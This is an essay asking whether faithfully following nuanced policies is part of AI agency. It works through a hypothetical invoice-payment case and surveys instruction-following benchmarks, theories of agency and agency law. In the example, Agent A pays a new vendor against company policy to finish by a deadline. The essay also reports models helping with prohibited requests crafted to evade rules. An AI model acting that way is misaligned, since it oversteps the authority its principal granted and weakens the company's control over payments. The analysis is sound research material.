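# Is faithfully following nuanced instructions an agentic capability in its own right?

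## What is being asked, and what counts as following an instruction

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, usually through tools such as a web browser, a payment system or a code editor. Most agents today combine a large language model with a harness, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the software that provides the control loop, executes tools and manages turns. The harness also gives the model its standing instructions, which have become long. Companies write handbooks, project rules and system prompts (text that the model receives before any user's request) and expect the agent to follow them over many steps. Researchers variously describe the ability to do so as part of agency, as a separate skill, or as more a matter of inclination than of skill.

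Suppose a company gives an agent forty invoices and asks it to clear them by the end of the day. The company's payment policy has four clauses:

1. An invoice above €5,000 needs approval before payment.
2. Only the finance manager, Ms Ortega, can give that approval.
3. Nobody may approve an invoice that he or she entered into the system.
4. Invoices from a new vendor wait until a member of staff has confirmed the vendor's bank details by telephone.

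Six of the forty invoices are above €5,000, and two smaller ones come from a vendor the company has never paid. Agent A asks Ms Ortega to approve the six, writes again after lunch when she hasn't answered, gets her approval, and has paid all forty by five o'clock, although nobody has phoned the new vendor. Agent B pays the thirty-two ordinary invoices, puts the new vendor's two on hold, and asks Ms Ortega about the other six, but doesn't follow up when she doesn't reply. Which agent is more capable?

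Task completion is the share of the requested result that an agent reaches, regardless of any rules it breaks. Agent A does better on this measure, with forty invoices paid to Agent B's thirty-two. The comparison is a little unfair to Agent B, because the policy forbade payment of two of the eight invoices it left unpaid. The company presumably wanted thirty-eight payments and two holds, and neither agent delivered that. Agent B does better on constraints, which are requirements on how a task may be done, including what an agent must not do. It broke none, while Agent A broke the fourth clause twice. Both agents would fail under a strict pass rate, which counts only attempts that meet every criterion.

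The four clauses together form a conditional policy, a standing set of rules whose requirements depend on the facts of the case. The fourth clause doesn't name the invoices to hold, so the agent has to find out which vendors are new. The agent also has to read the clauses as their author meant them, which is what "faithful" adds to "following". If a vendor splits a €9,000 job into two invoices of €4,500, a literal reading of the threshold lets both through, although the person who wrote it would probably want Ms Ortega to see them. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) describes an experiment on this difference. One version of its agent treats the user's instruction as the complete specification, while another treats it as evidence of what the user wants, and so inspects the project, asks questions and works out the remaining requirements. Faithful following also rules out the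 opposite error, such as reasoning that a hold could not have been meant for so well-known a vendor.

Agent A may have paid the new vendor because it lost track of the fourth clause, or it may have kept track of the clause and paid anyway. The payment log would look the same in either case. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", with the quotation marks as a warning against reading too much into the word. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity (or disposition), which is what it tends to do.

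Ability and tendency also behave differently when measured. In the standard statistical model of test-taking, the chance of success on an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness of the transition and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that a tendency needs a second curve, which falls where the first one rises, so that success is likely only when the tendency lies within a band. For example, a system with too little caution about invoices pays the new vendor at once, while one with too much pays no invoices. Across the six model families they tested, ability and tendency together predicted performance better than either did alone.

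### Three views of policy-following

On the part-of-agency view, following policies faithfully is one of the abilities that make up agency, alongside planning or recovering from errors. An agent that clears invoices for a real company has to follow that company's rules, and it is a weaker agent if it loses track of a rule halfway through the day. On this view, a measure of agentic capability should include policy-following, and Agent A's forty payments should not count as a full success.

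Holders of the separate-ability view think following nuanced instructions is a real ability but distinct from agency. On this view, a system can be good at getting things done and poor at doing them as told, or the reverse, so a good evaluation would report a score for each, with Agent A ahead on one and Agent B on the other. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, leans this way in a May 2026 post by Ai2, a research institute. Jackson says complex instruction following overlaps little with the capabilities most laboratories train for and rarely improves as a by-product of progress in coding and tool use.

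The disposition view attributes most failures to a system's inclinations. On this view, Agent A could have held the two invoices but did not, so its failure is a problem of alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and a capability score should leave it out. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give a similar example of a system that can assign staff in the most productive way but assigns them badly because of a bias about gender or age. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes roughly the same distinction in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which lists autonomous operation, long-horizon planning and tool use as capabilities and "misalignment with human intent" as a propensity. It also lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, though that could as easily be a shortfall of ability.

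### Instructions that a program can check

Harding and Sharadin point out that we must decide what counts as success before we can assess a claim about an ability. This was the main obstacle to testing instruction following, and the early tests avoided it by choosing cases where success was easy to judge. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) observed that two readers may well disagree on whether a text obeys "write with a funny tone". Their test, IFEval, therefore uses only instructions that a short program can verify, such as using at least 400 words, avoiding commas, answering entirely in lower case, or mentioning a keyword three times. It has 25 types of instruction and 541 prompts, each of which adds one or more of these instructions to an ordinary request.

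Even these have edge cases. A model told to end an email with a certain sentence may put the sentence in bold, and a plain text comparison then fails it. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported both a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also tries versions of the answer without asterisks, without the first line or without the last line, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This counts some real failures as passes (an answer over its word limit may pass once it loses a line), so they kept the strict score as the main one. By that score, GPT-4 at the end of 2023 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions and satisfied every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. The much smaller PaLM 2 S scored 55.8% and 43.1%.

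By 2025 IFEval scores no longer distinguished models. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, report that many leading models scored above 80%, including some with as few as two billion parameters. They suspected that developers had trained on IFEval's 25 constraint types, and built IFBench to find out. It has 58 new constraints in seven categories (count, ratio, words, sentence, format, custom and copy), such as a requirement to write two declarative sentences for every question. They added these constraints to 300 prompts from real conversations that had been held out of the public release of that data, so that neither the requests nor the constraints could be familiar to the models. The constraint either comes with the request or comes after the model has answered, when the user asks for a rewrite that obeys it.

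The task and the scoring were the same as before, yet models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints. This matters for any claim that instruction following is an ability, because an ability should carry over to instructions the system has not practised. Scores have since risen, with the best model reaching 82.9% in May 2026, according to Ai2. IFBench is now part of a composite index of model quality.

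Both tests measure obedience only where a program can check it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) suggests that this leaves out a good deal. The study audited an agent for guided reflection against its own system prompt, which contained both countable rules, such as a two-sentence cap on replies, and rules about manner, such as not being overly agreeable. Whether the agent obeyed depended on the kind of rule. It did not follow the rules about manner, and it validated the user in about a third of its turns, even when only praise with real content was counted. The study covered one model under two prompts, so the result may not generalize far. Still, a payment policy contains both kinds of rule. A program can check whether an invoice exceeds €5,000, but it can hardly check whether an agent respected the purpose of the limit.

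### AgentIF and the instructions that agents receive

IFEval's prompts are also short, a few dozen words with one or two constraints each, and they have no conditions and no tools. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models on the kind of instructions that agents work under in practice. It starts from the system prompts of 50 applications, 40 from public repositories (including the coding tool Cursor and the general agent Manus) and 10 from industrial workflows. GPT-4o drafted about twenty user requests for each, a filter removed near-duplicates, and human annotators rewrote the rest. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and the longest is 15,630 words.

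Qi and colleagues sort these constraints by content and by presentation. A constraint's content can concern formatting, tools (such as which functions the model may call and with what parameters) or meaning (such as completeness or tone). Its presentation can be plain, conditional or implicit in an example that the model should imitate. The fourth clause of the invoice policy would count as a conditional constraint. To score a conditional constraint, they first establish whether its condition holds and leave the constraint out if it does not. A program checks what it can and a language model judges the rest. Some constraints need both, as when a model has to find the abstract before a program can count its words.

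Success rates on AgentIF, in per cent, for six of the fifteen models that Qi and colleagues tested:

| Model | Plain constraints | Conditional constraints | Tool constraints | All constraints | Instructions met in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8 | 37.5 | 43.2 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 35.1 | 43.2 | 58.5 | 26.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 58.1 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1 | 41.4 | 44.4 | 57.9 | 22.2 |
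| Crab-DPO-7B | 48.3 | 24.3 | 41.9 | 47.2 | 10.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.9 | 29.2 | 39.8 | 46.8 | 11.5 |

No model met more than 59.8% of the constraints or more than 27.2% of the instructions in full. GPT-4o had scored 87.0 on IFEval. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the pattern of results matters more than the scores. If failures were independent across constraints, a model that met 60% of them would meet twelve at once about 0.2% of the time. The observed share is over a hundred times higher, partly because constraints don't count when their condition doesn't hold, but also because failures are concentrated in the harder instructions. Models met almost no instruction longer than 6,000 words in full.

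Models did worst on conditional constraints. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed, deleted the condition so that the rule always applied, and ran the models again. In more than 30% of cases the model now complied, which suggests that it could do what the rule required but had misjudged whether the rule applied. In the remaining cases, the model broke the rule even when it plainly applied.

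Qi and colleagues found that models with an explicit reasoning stage generally did better, and inferred that complex instruction following draws on reasoning. But at the top of the ranking, o1-mini beat GPT-4o, which has no such stage, by only about one point. Crab, a model trained specifically to follow instructions, did no better overall than Mistral-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size.

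For the invoice question, AgentIF has one large gap. It gives a model an agent's instructions but grades a single final response, so the model never has to keep following a rule while it works. Later tests come closer to measuring this. *Harness-IF* (2026) scores 256 rules across 60 multi-turn coding tasks, and all 12 frontier models it tested did worse on rules that went against their usual behavior. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), which is unrelated to AgentIF despite its name, grades the files an agent produces as well as its text.

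Qi and colleagues write in their introduction that correctly following such instructions is "a prerequisite for solving these tasks and reflects a fundamental ...". This attributes the capability to the language model, which leaves open whether it is part of agency or separate from it. Their test also shows that a model broke a constraint but not whether it could have kept it, so instruction following could still be a disposition rather than a capability. Whether it is a prerequisite depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to pay forty invoices, Agent A completed it without following the policy, so faithful following was not a prerequisite. If the task is to pay them under the policy, following the policy is part of the task by definition, but whether the definition of an agent's ability should include it remains unsettled.

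## Whether the meaning of agency includes following instructions

If the definition of agency included following instructions, the part-of-agency view would be true without any need for an experiment. But researchers have never agreed on a definition. Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the disagreement back to 1973, when a computer science paper described an agent as something that plays a role on cue, according to a script. Autonomy, goals and responsiveness to the environment later became the usual ingredients. In the 1980s and 1990s, some researchers added benevolence, which is close to a willingness to follow instructions. *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm* describes two versions of it. For Jennings and Wooldridge, a benevolent agent helps another agent whenever asked, while for Conte and Castelfranchi it adopts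 the other's goals without waiting for a request. The main definitions have since dropped benevolence and have not replaced it with following instructions.

### Where current definitions would put it

Recent accounts treat agency as a matter of degree and break it into components. Bent sets a minimum (a system must change its environment, pursue goals over several steps and keep track of the state of things), then grades systems on five dimensions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses the same five to sort existing tests and metrics for agents. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper, also lists four, as does *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*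 (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which draws them from seven definitions in computer science. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI, 2026) instead relies on an experiment, sorting models' failures in a simulated workplace into five levels of ability.

| Account | Components of agency | Nearest place for following a policy |
|---|---|---|
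| Lassiter and Bent | Environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behavior, temporal coherence | Safety measures under autonomy |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | None |
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution | Instructions as a kind of goal |
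| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Constraints that make a goal more complex |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Tool use, planning, adaptability, groundedness, common-sense reasoning | Spread over several levels |

Instructions fit most naturally into the meaning of agency as part of the agent's goal. Shavit and colleagues assume in a footnote that an agent's goals can come from outside, "such as following a set of provided instructions". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that adding constraints to a goal makes it more complex, and that more capable agents can pursue more complex goals. They suggest measuring complexity by the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. On this view, paying forty invoices under the four clauses is a harder goal than paying them without the clauses, and Agent A swapped the harder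 goal for the easier one. The measure doesn't distinguish sensible clauses from pointless ones, however, since both lengthen the description.

This reading fits the view that following instructions is part of agency, but it is almost too broad. Any requirement can go into the goal, including a rule about tone or the color of a spreadsheet, and then every shortfall counts as a shortfall of agency. Shavit and colleagues don't keep to this reading. They define user-alignment as a system's propensity to follow the goals that a user specifies. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. They write that the developer could have prevented this by improving the system's reliability and its user-alignment. So the content of the instructions adds to the complexity of the goal, while following them depends partly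 on the system's propensity to do so.

Lassiter and Bent treat rule-breaking as a safety issue and put it under autonomy, because harmful behavior becomes more likely as agents act more independently. Their measures include compliance (the share of tasks in which the agent broke no constraint) and a risk score that multiplies the rate of breaches by their average severity. If each invoice counts as a task, Agent A, which broke a rule on two of forty, has a compliance of 0.95. If a judge rates both breaches as medium, which the scheme scores as 0.5, Agent A's risk is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Agent B has a compliance of 1 and a risk of zero.

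The same list contains the human intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in, for instance with a manual approval. Agent A sent six of its forty invoices to Ms Ortega, as the first clause required, so its rate is 15 per cent. An agent that ignored the clause and paid all forty without asking would have a rate of zero and look the most autonomous. Measuring autonomy by interventions alone therefore penalizes agents for obeying rules that require approval.

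Ritchie and colleagues tested models as customer support agents for CoreCraft, a simulated online retailer of computer parts, on 150 tasks written by people with customer support experience. A language model graded the results against detailed rubrics written by human experts. The best model in December 2025, GPT-5.2, completed 61 per cent of the tasks. These models are now a year old, so how the study classifies failures is more interesting than the scores. It sorts them into five levels. The bottom two are tool use and planning, followed by adaptability (changing approach when something unexpected happens), groundedness (keeping to the facts of the situation) and, at the top, common-sense reasoning. Weaker models failed mostly at the bottom two levels, and Surge AI writes in a blog post on the study that models unreliable at tool use and planning are chatbots with access to tools, not agents.

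Failures to follow instructions appear at several levels of agentic capability. When a task asked for customers whose orders were fulfilled, paid or pending, GPT-4o searched only for fulfilled orders, which Surge AI classed as a planning failure. Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from 2024 although its system prompt gave the date as September 2025. Surge AI classed this as a failure of groundedness, which it also describes as "no wandering off-script". GPT-5 was too literal with a customer asking about graphics cards, who wrote that the name on the account should be set to Sarah Kim. She was only explaining who she was, but the model took this as an order to change the name. Ritchie and colleagues put that mistake at the top level, which they describe as inference "beyond explicit instructions", although the model had misread an explicit sentence.

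If every failure to follow instructions has its cause on one of the five levels, a sixth level would add nothing, which gives some support to the part-of-agency view. The evidence is thin, though. Ritchie and colleagues sorted only failed runs, and a run counted as successful if its final answer or action was correct. A run that reached the right result by a forbidden route would therefore not have been sorted, unless the rubric happened to mention the rule. The sorting was also qualitative. They leave it to future work to count the failures at each level and to look separately at tasks that involve applying a policy.

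AI companies offer their customers definitions that differ over whether an agent works for somebody. Lassiter and Bent quote two of them as an example of the confusion. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names the model, the tools and the instructions as an agent's three core components, and its introductory page *Agents* describes agents as executing instructions as well as making decisions. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates agents from workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths that a programmer fixed beforehand. According to Anthropic, agents have become practical because models have got better at understanding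 complex inputs, reasoning and planning, using tools reliably and recovering from errors, a list that doesn't include following instructions.

Agents A and B both fit Anthropic's definition, since each chose its own way through the forty invoices. OpenAI's phrase is harder to apply to Agent A, which paid the new vendor with the company's money but against the company's rules. Even so, an agent has instructions because of how somebody built it, and it can still follow them badly. The OpenAI guide treats this as an engineering problem. It advises developers to consider splitting the work among several agents when an agent fails on complicated instructions or its prompt has many if-then-else branches.

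### Working without guidance

The case against counting instruction-following as part of agency starts from autonomy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find in all seven of the definitions they compare. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. A payment policy is external guidance, so an agent that needs the policy to do its work well is less autonomous than one that would do equally well without it. It would therefore be odd to count skill at using such guidance as part of autonomy.

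Chan and colleagues offer a stronger version with their idea of underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without a concrete specification of how to reach it. To produce a literature review with a search engine, the user has to type each query, pick the papers and compile the notes, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. They also deny agency to factory robots that run for long periods unattended, because the robots stay in the factory and affect only the product they are making. Shavit and colleagues likewise describe agentic systems as acting toward their goals without anyone having specified their behavior in advance. A handbook largely specifies behavior in advance, so an agent that follows one would seem to be less of an agent.

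Much of the argument depends on leaving one word out of Bent's original framework, which defines autonomy as the ability to operate without *constant* external guidance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly speak of agents that don't require step-by-step guidance. Both phrases are about supervision during the work, and the amount of supervision an agent gets is a poor guide to how many rules it was given beforehand. One company may give its agent a sixty-page handbook on Monday and not check on it until Friday, while another may give its agent no rules but have a manager confirm every payment. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* describes an agent that acts independently "within guardrails set by humans".

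Bent does place tightly bounded systems low on the scale of autonomy. The lowest example is an automated trading system that works alone within strict parameters, and the highest is a manufacturing controller that reorganizes production after an unforeseen combination of breakdowns. But the examples differ mainly in how well they handle unexpected events. The trading system has fixed fallbacks, such as halting trades, while the controller generates new ones. An agent could have many rules and still be good at handling situations the rules don't cover.

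Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further and separate autonomy from agency. They define autonomy as how far the designer has built the agent to operate without the user's involvement, and they grade it by the user's role, from operator (who directs the work) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (who can only watch). Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unattended has low agency and high autonomy, while one with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Since the designer chooses the level of autonomy, a very capable agent may have hardly any. On this account, an agent that asks Ms Ortega for approval gives up some autonomy but no agency.

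The invoice policy combines rules with supervision, because the approvals and the phone call both need a person to act while the work is going on. An agent that follows the policy therefore depends on other people for eight of the forty invoices and handles the other thirty-two alone. A company that couldn't trust the agent to recognize the eight would have to watch all forty, so following the policy well gives the agent more autonomy overall. A 2025 survey of 306 practitioners, cited by Ritchie and colleagues, is consistent with this. In it, 68 per cent of the agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and reliability was the main difficulty. Still, something can earn an agent more freedom without being part of its agency, as a good reputation does for an employee.

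The distinction between rules and supervision doesn't settle the question of underspecification, which concerns what the agent learned beforehand. Chan and colleagues grade a system by what it can do without a specification. A cook who can make dinner without a recipe can still do so when given one. Similarly, an agent with a policy has less opportunity to show that it could manage without one, but it hasn't lost the ability.

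A policy also specifies less than a script does. The four clauses forbid some payments and set conditions on others, but they leave the agent to choose the order of the work, how often to chase Ms Ortega and what to do when she is away. They even add decisions, such as which vendors count as new. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for businesses, contrasts agents with traditional automation, for which somebody has to map every step in advance. Four clauses fall far short of that, but four thousand might not, and an agent with a rule for every conceivable case would only have to look up the right one. Anyone who accepts Chan and colleagues' characteristics should agree that agency declines at some point as rules are added.

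The argument from autonomy establishes that a system could be highly agentic with no policy to follow. Policy-following could still be part of agency, because other accepted parts also matter only sometimes. For example, Ritchie and colleagues list adaptability, which a system would never need if its plans always worked.

### Plans of one's own and rules from others

Philosophers of action offer a better reason than any of the lists to count following instructions as part of agency. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that agents with limited time can't weigh every option at every moment, so they make partial plans early and fill in the details later. A plan requires them to work out the means. For example, someone who plans to be in Paris on Friday has to find a train. A plan also rules out conflicting options. Someone with a dentist's appointment at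 three doesn't weigh the merits of a lunch that lasts until four, and chooses only among options that fit the appointment.

Bratman and two AI researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned this into a design for artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). A compatibility filter removes options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, and a separate override can reopen a plan when something important enough comes up. Let O be the set of options the agent has thought of, P its plans, B its beliefs and u(o) the value of an option o. The admissible options are A = {o ∈ O : o is compatible with P, given B}, and the agent picks the option in A with the highest u(o). A company's policy N can be added to the same check, so that A contains only the options compatible with both P and N.

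Bratman also allowed for general plans, which he too called policies. A driver may have a policy of fastening the seat belt on every trip and can suspend it in an unusual case without giving it up. A company's rule about new vendors has the same form and also allows exceptions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a philosophical tradition that sees the capacity to adopt such policies as a higher type of agency. A dog eats when it is hungry, while a person can reflect on the habit of eating under stress and adopt a policy about it.

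Joseph Raz reached a similar structure by thinking about obedience. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he considers two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, who weighs the reasons on both sides and decides. The arbitration would be pointless if the two people then reweighed those reasons and counted the decision as just one more. Raz concludes that a directive from a legitimate authority should replace some of a person's other reasons, not simply be added to them. Reasons that the directive doesn't cover still count.

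Suppose Agent A treats the clause about new vendors as one consideration among others. Breaking it loses 5 points and clearing the two invoices on time gains 3, so the agent holds the invoices. By four o'clock the deadline is more pressing, clearing them gains 6, and the agent pays. An agent that took the clause as Raz describes would hold the invoices both times, because the author of the clause knew that invoices have deadlines and had already allowed for that. It could still act on a reason the author hadn't considered, for example that a late payment would cut off a hospital's electricity. The two agents would behave identically in most tests and differ only when breaking the rule became valuable enough, so an evaluator who never tests that situation can't tell which agent is being tested.

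An agent may use the same machinery to follow somebody else's policy as to follow its own plans. Raz's earlier book, *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), gives a reason to think so. It argues that personal decisions also work by exclusion, since to decide is partly to stop weighing the options. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro took the comparison further in *Legality* (2011), which describes laws as plans, or something like plans, that some people make for others. An agent that can keep to its own plan through a long task, and notice and drop later options that conflict with it, has much of what it needs to do the same with a policy it receives.

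But people usually know why they made a plan, whereas an agent following somebody else's policy has to work out what the author meant, as with the split €9,000 job. People may also revise their own plans when circumstances change, and Bratman's account depends on this, since they would otherwise be stuck with plans that no longer made sense. An agent that revised the company's policy in the same way could find a reason to pay a well-known vendor without the phone call. It has to recognize both that the clause may not fit the case and that only the company can change it, so it should take the matter to Ms Ortega.

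The largest difference is that an agent usually wants to carry out its own plan but has to adopt a policy that comes from outside. Raz held that a directive normally binds people when following it would serve the reasons that already apply to them better than using their own judgment would. A payment agent has no money at stake, and it isn't obvious which reasons of its own the clause could serve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this kind of difficulty by not requiring AI agents to have humanlike mental states. Adopting a policy can then simply mean that the policy comes to govern what the system does.

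According to *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, an agent may adopt another's goal for its own advantage, as people do when they feed chickens to have more to eat, or because the two share the goal. Whether a system adopts a policy depends largely on its inclination, but keeping its actions within that policy takes ability, which may well be the same ability that keeps it to its own plans.

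That last suggestion is a hypothesis about language models, since Bratman's account is about humans. A model may have no filter, or it may use different processes to handle the steps of its own plan and the rules in its system prompt. Researchers can test the hypothesis by checking whether models that lose track of their own plans also tend to lose track of other people's policies.

### Acting for a principal

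The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of American common law, is often cited by courts. Its first section defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, consents to act on behalf of another, the principal, and subject to the principal's control. An estate agent is an agent in this legal sense. OpenAI's "on your behalf" echoes it, while Anthropic's definition is closer to the sense used in philosophy, where an agent is simply someone who acts on purpose. Economists also speak of principals and agents, but in their principal-agent theory, as Chan and colleagues summarize it, the two parties have different incentives and information, and the principal doesn't tell the agent how to complete the task.

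Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to act only within the authority that the principal has actually given, and to comply with "all lawful instructions" from the principal, or from people the principal designates, about its actions on the principal's behalf. The section has no exception for instructions that the agent thinks unwise, which fits Raz's account of a directive. But literal compliance isn't always enough. Under section 2.02, the agent's authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's communications and objectives, and if the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning counts. A human clerk who knew why the company had set the €5,000 limit would struggle to defend paying two €4,500 invoices for one job. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that other parts of agency law are also relevant to AI agents, including the rules on loyalty, disclosing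 information and delegating to subagents.

The legal meaning of agency includes following instructions. A wholesaler who buys goods and resells them, for example, isn't the manufacturer's agent because the wholesaler isn't subject to the manufacturer's control. But the law treats following instructions as a duty, not an ability. A person takes on the duty by agreeing to act for someone and can end it by resigning, and neither step changes the person's skills. An agent who could follow an instruction but refuses has broken the duty and may be liable for the damage, though disobedience doesn't by itself end the agency.

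The legal sense applies to software only by analogy. According to the commentary in the Restatement, a computer program can't be a legal agent and is instead an instrument of the people who use it. A program can't give the consent that the definition requires, so any duty to follow the payment policy would lie with the people or companies that run Agent A. The analogy is still useful because the Restatement distinguishes compliance from competence.

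Complying with an instruction requires understanding it, remembering it and noticing when it applies. These abilities come under section 8.08, which requires an agent to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. Keeping track of a client's standing rules is surely part of normal competence for anyone who pays invoices for a living. A human in Agent A's place who lost track of the fourth clause would therefore fall short under both section 8.08 and section 8.09. One who remembered the clause and paid the new vendor anyway to finish by five o'clock might be competent but would still have breached section 8.09.

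## Working out what a conditional policy requires

An agent that has accepted the duty to follow a payment policy still has to work out what the policy requires for a particular invoice. It has to find the clauses that apply, establish the facts they mention, combine them, interpret their vague terms and decide which source prevails when two disagree. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) note in *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment in Language Models with Policy Reasoning Traces* that human experts assess compliance in a similarly systematic way. If all of these steps also occur in work without rules, policy-following may just be ordinary agency applied to a document. Any step that occurs only in work with rules would be evidence that policy-following is a separate ability.

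### The invoice policy as a procedure

Let *a* be the amount of an invoice in euros, *e* the person who entered it into the system and *v* the vendor. Read literally, the four clauses allow payment exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- *a* ≤ 5,000, or Ms Ortega has approved the invoice and *e* is somebody else;
- *v* is not a new vendor, or a member of staff has confirmed *v*'s bank details by telephone.

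The conditions depend on five yes-or-no facts: whether the amount is above €5,000, whether Ms Ortega has approved, whether she entered the invoice herself, whether the vendor is new and whether somebody has phoned. Five such facts have 32 combinations, of which 15 allow payment. In the other 17 the agent has to do something other than pay, and the conditions don't settle what. A usable procedure therefore needs more steps:

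1. Look up the amount, the vendor and the person who entered the invoice.
2. If the company has never paid this vendor, look for a record of the telephone call. If there is none, hold the invoice and ask a member of staff to call.
3. Check whether the invoice is part of a larger job. If the whole job comes to €5,000 or less, no approval is necessary.
4. If the job comes to more, check whether Ms Ortega entered the invoice. If she did, hold it and tell the company that nobody can approve it.
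5. Otherwise ask Ms Ortega for approval, and ask again if she doesn't answer.
6. Pay once nothing is outstanding.

Step 4 has to be inferred from two clauses of the policy: only Ms Ortega can approve large invoices, and nobody can approve an invoice they entered. Whoever wrote the policy probably never thought of this case. An agent that reads each clause separately would ask Ms Ortega to approve an invoice she entered, and she might well do it.

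### Finding the clause and the facts

Finding the right clause is like other searches agents carry out, such as finding the function that causes a bug. But a bug usually produces an error that prompts the search, while an invoice from a new vendor looks like any other invoice, so the agent has to look for a rule without any sign that one applies.

*COMPASS* (Choi, Lee et al., 2026) measures how well chatbots apply a company's lists of what they may do and what they must refuse. It uses 5,920 generated and validated requests across eight industries, some routine and some written as difficult edge cases. The seven models tested handled more than 95% of the legitimate requests correctly, but refused only 13–40% of the prohibited requests written to get around the rules. The high score on legitimate requests is weak evidence of policy-following, because a model that ignored the policy would also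 help with most of them. The low refusal rate is more informative, but the models may have either failed to recognize that the prohibition covered the request or recognized it and helped anyway.

AIM Intelligence (2026), a company involved in the study, says the test evaluates selecting the policy, interpreting it, resolving conflicts and justifying the decision. It doesn't list establishing facts, which matters less for a chatbot than for an agent with access to records.

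In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) at IBM tested separately how well models find the relevant clauses. They gave models an airline's policy and asked which passages governed each of 14 tools, such as the one that cancels a reservation. GPT-4o found only 77% of the relevant passages, though 88% of the passages it chose were correct. Its combined score fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when the researchers added irrelevant rules from another business to the end of the policy. Models have improved since, but missing a passage is still the more serious error, because a reviewer can strike out a wrong passage more easily than notice an absent one.

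Establishing facts is closer to ordinary agentic work. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed SOPBench, tests it in detail with 663 tasks in five settings: a bank, a motor-vehicle office, a library, a healthcare provider and an online market. Before performing a service, the agent must verify a single condition, several that must all hold, several of which at least one must hold, or a chain of conditions in a fixed order. For example, before renewing a vehicle's insurance, the agent must verify first that the user has a registered vehicle and then that the vehicle is currently insured.

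The agent reads these rules as text, while a program uses the same rules in code to work out the correct result. A run passes only if the agent broke no condition, left the database in the correct state and made the necessary lookups before acting. The last requirement catches agents that guess correctly without checking. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. Li and colleagues ran the reasoning model o1 only in healthcare, where it passed 92% of the tasks and GPT-4o passed 74%. Agents did worse when the conditions were more complex or users tried to talk them out of a rule.

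Li and colleagues think their tasks require finding the relevant constraints and the actions that verify them, and reasoning about whether the constraints hold. Neither ability is specific to following rules, and o1's high score also suggests that much of the performance comes from general reasoning. This favors the view that the fact-finding step is part of general agentic ability.

Still, facts that matter only because of a rule are easier to overlook. An agent has to find a vendor's account number before it can send the money, but it can pay the invoice without ever checking who entered it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied such cases in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test. With the inexpensive model GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures they observed were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong although no tool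 had returned an error that could have prompted the agent to correct its work.

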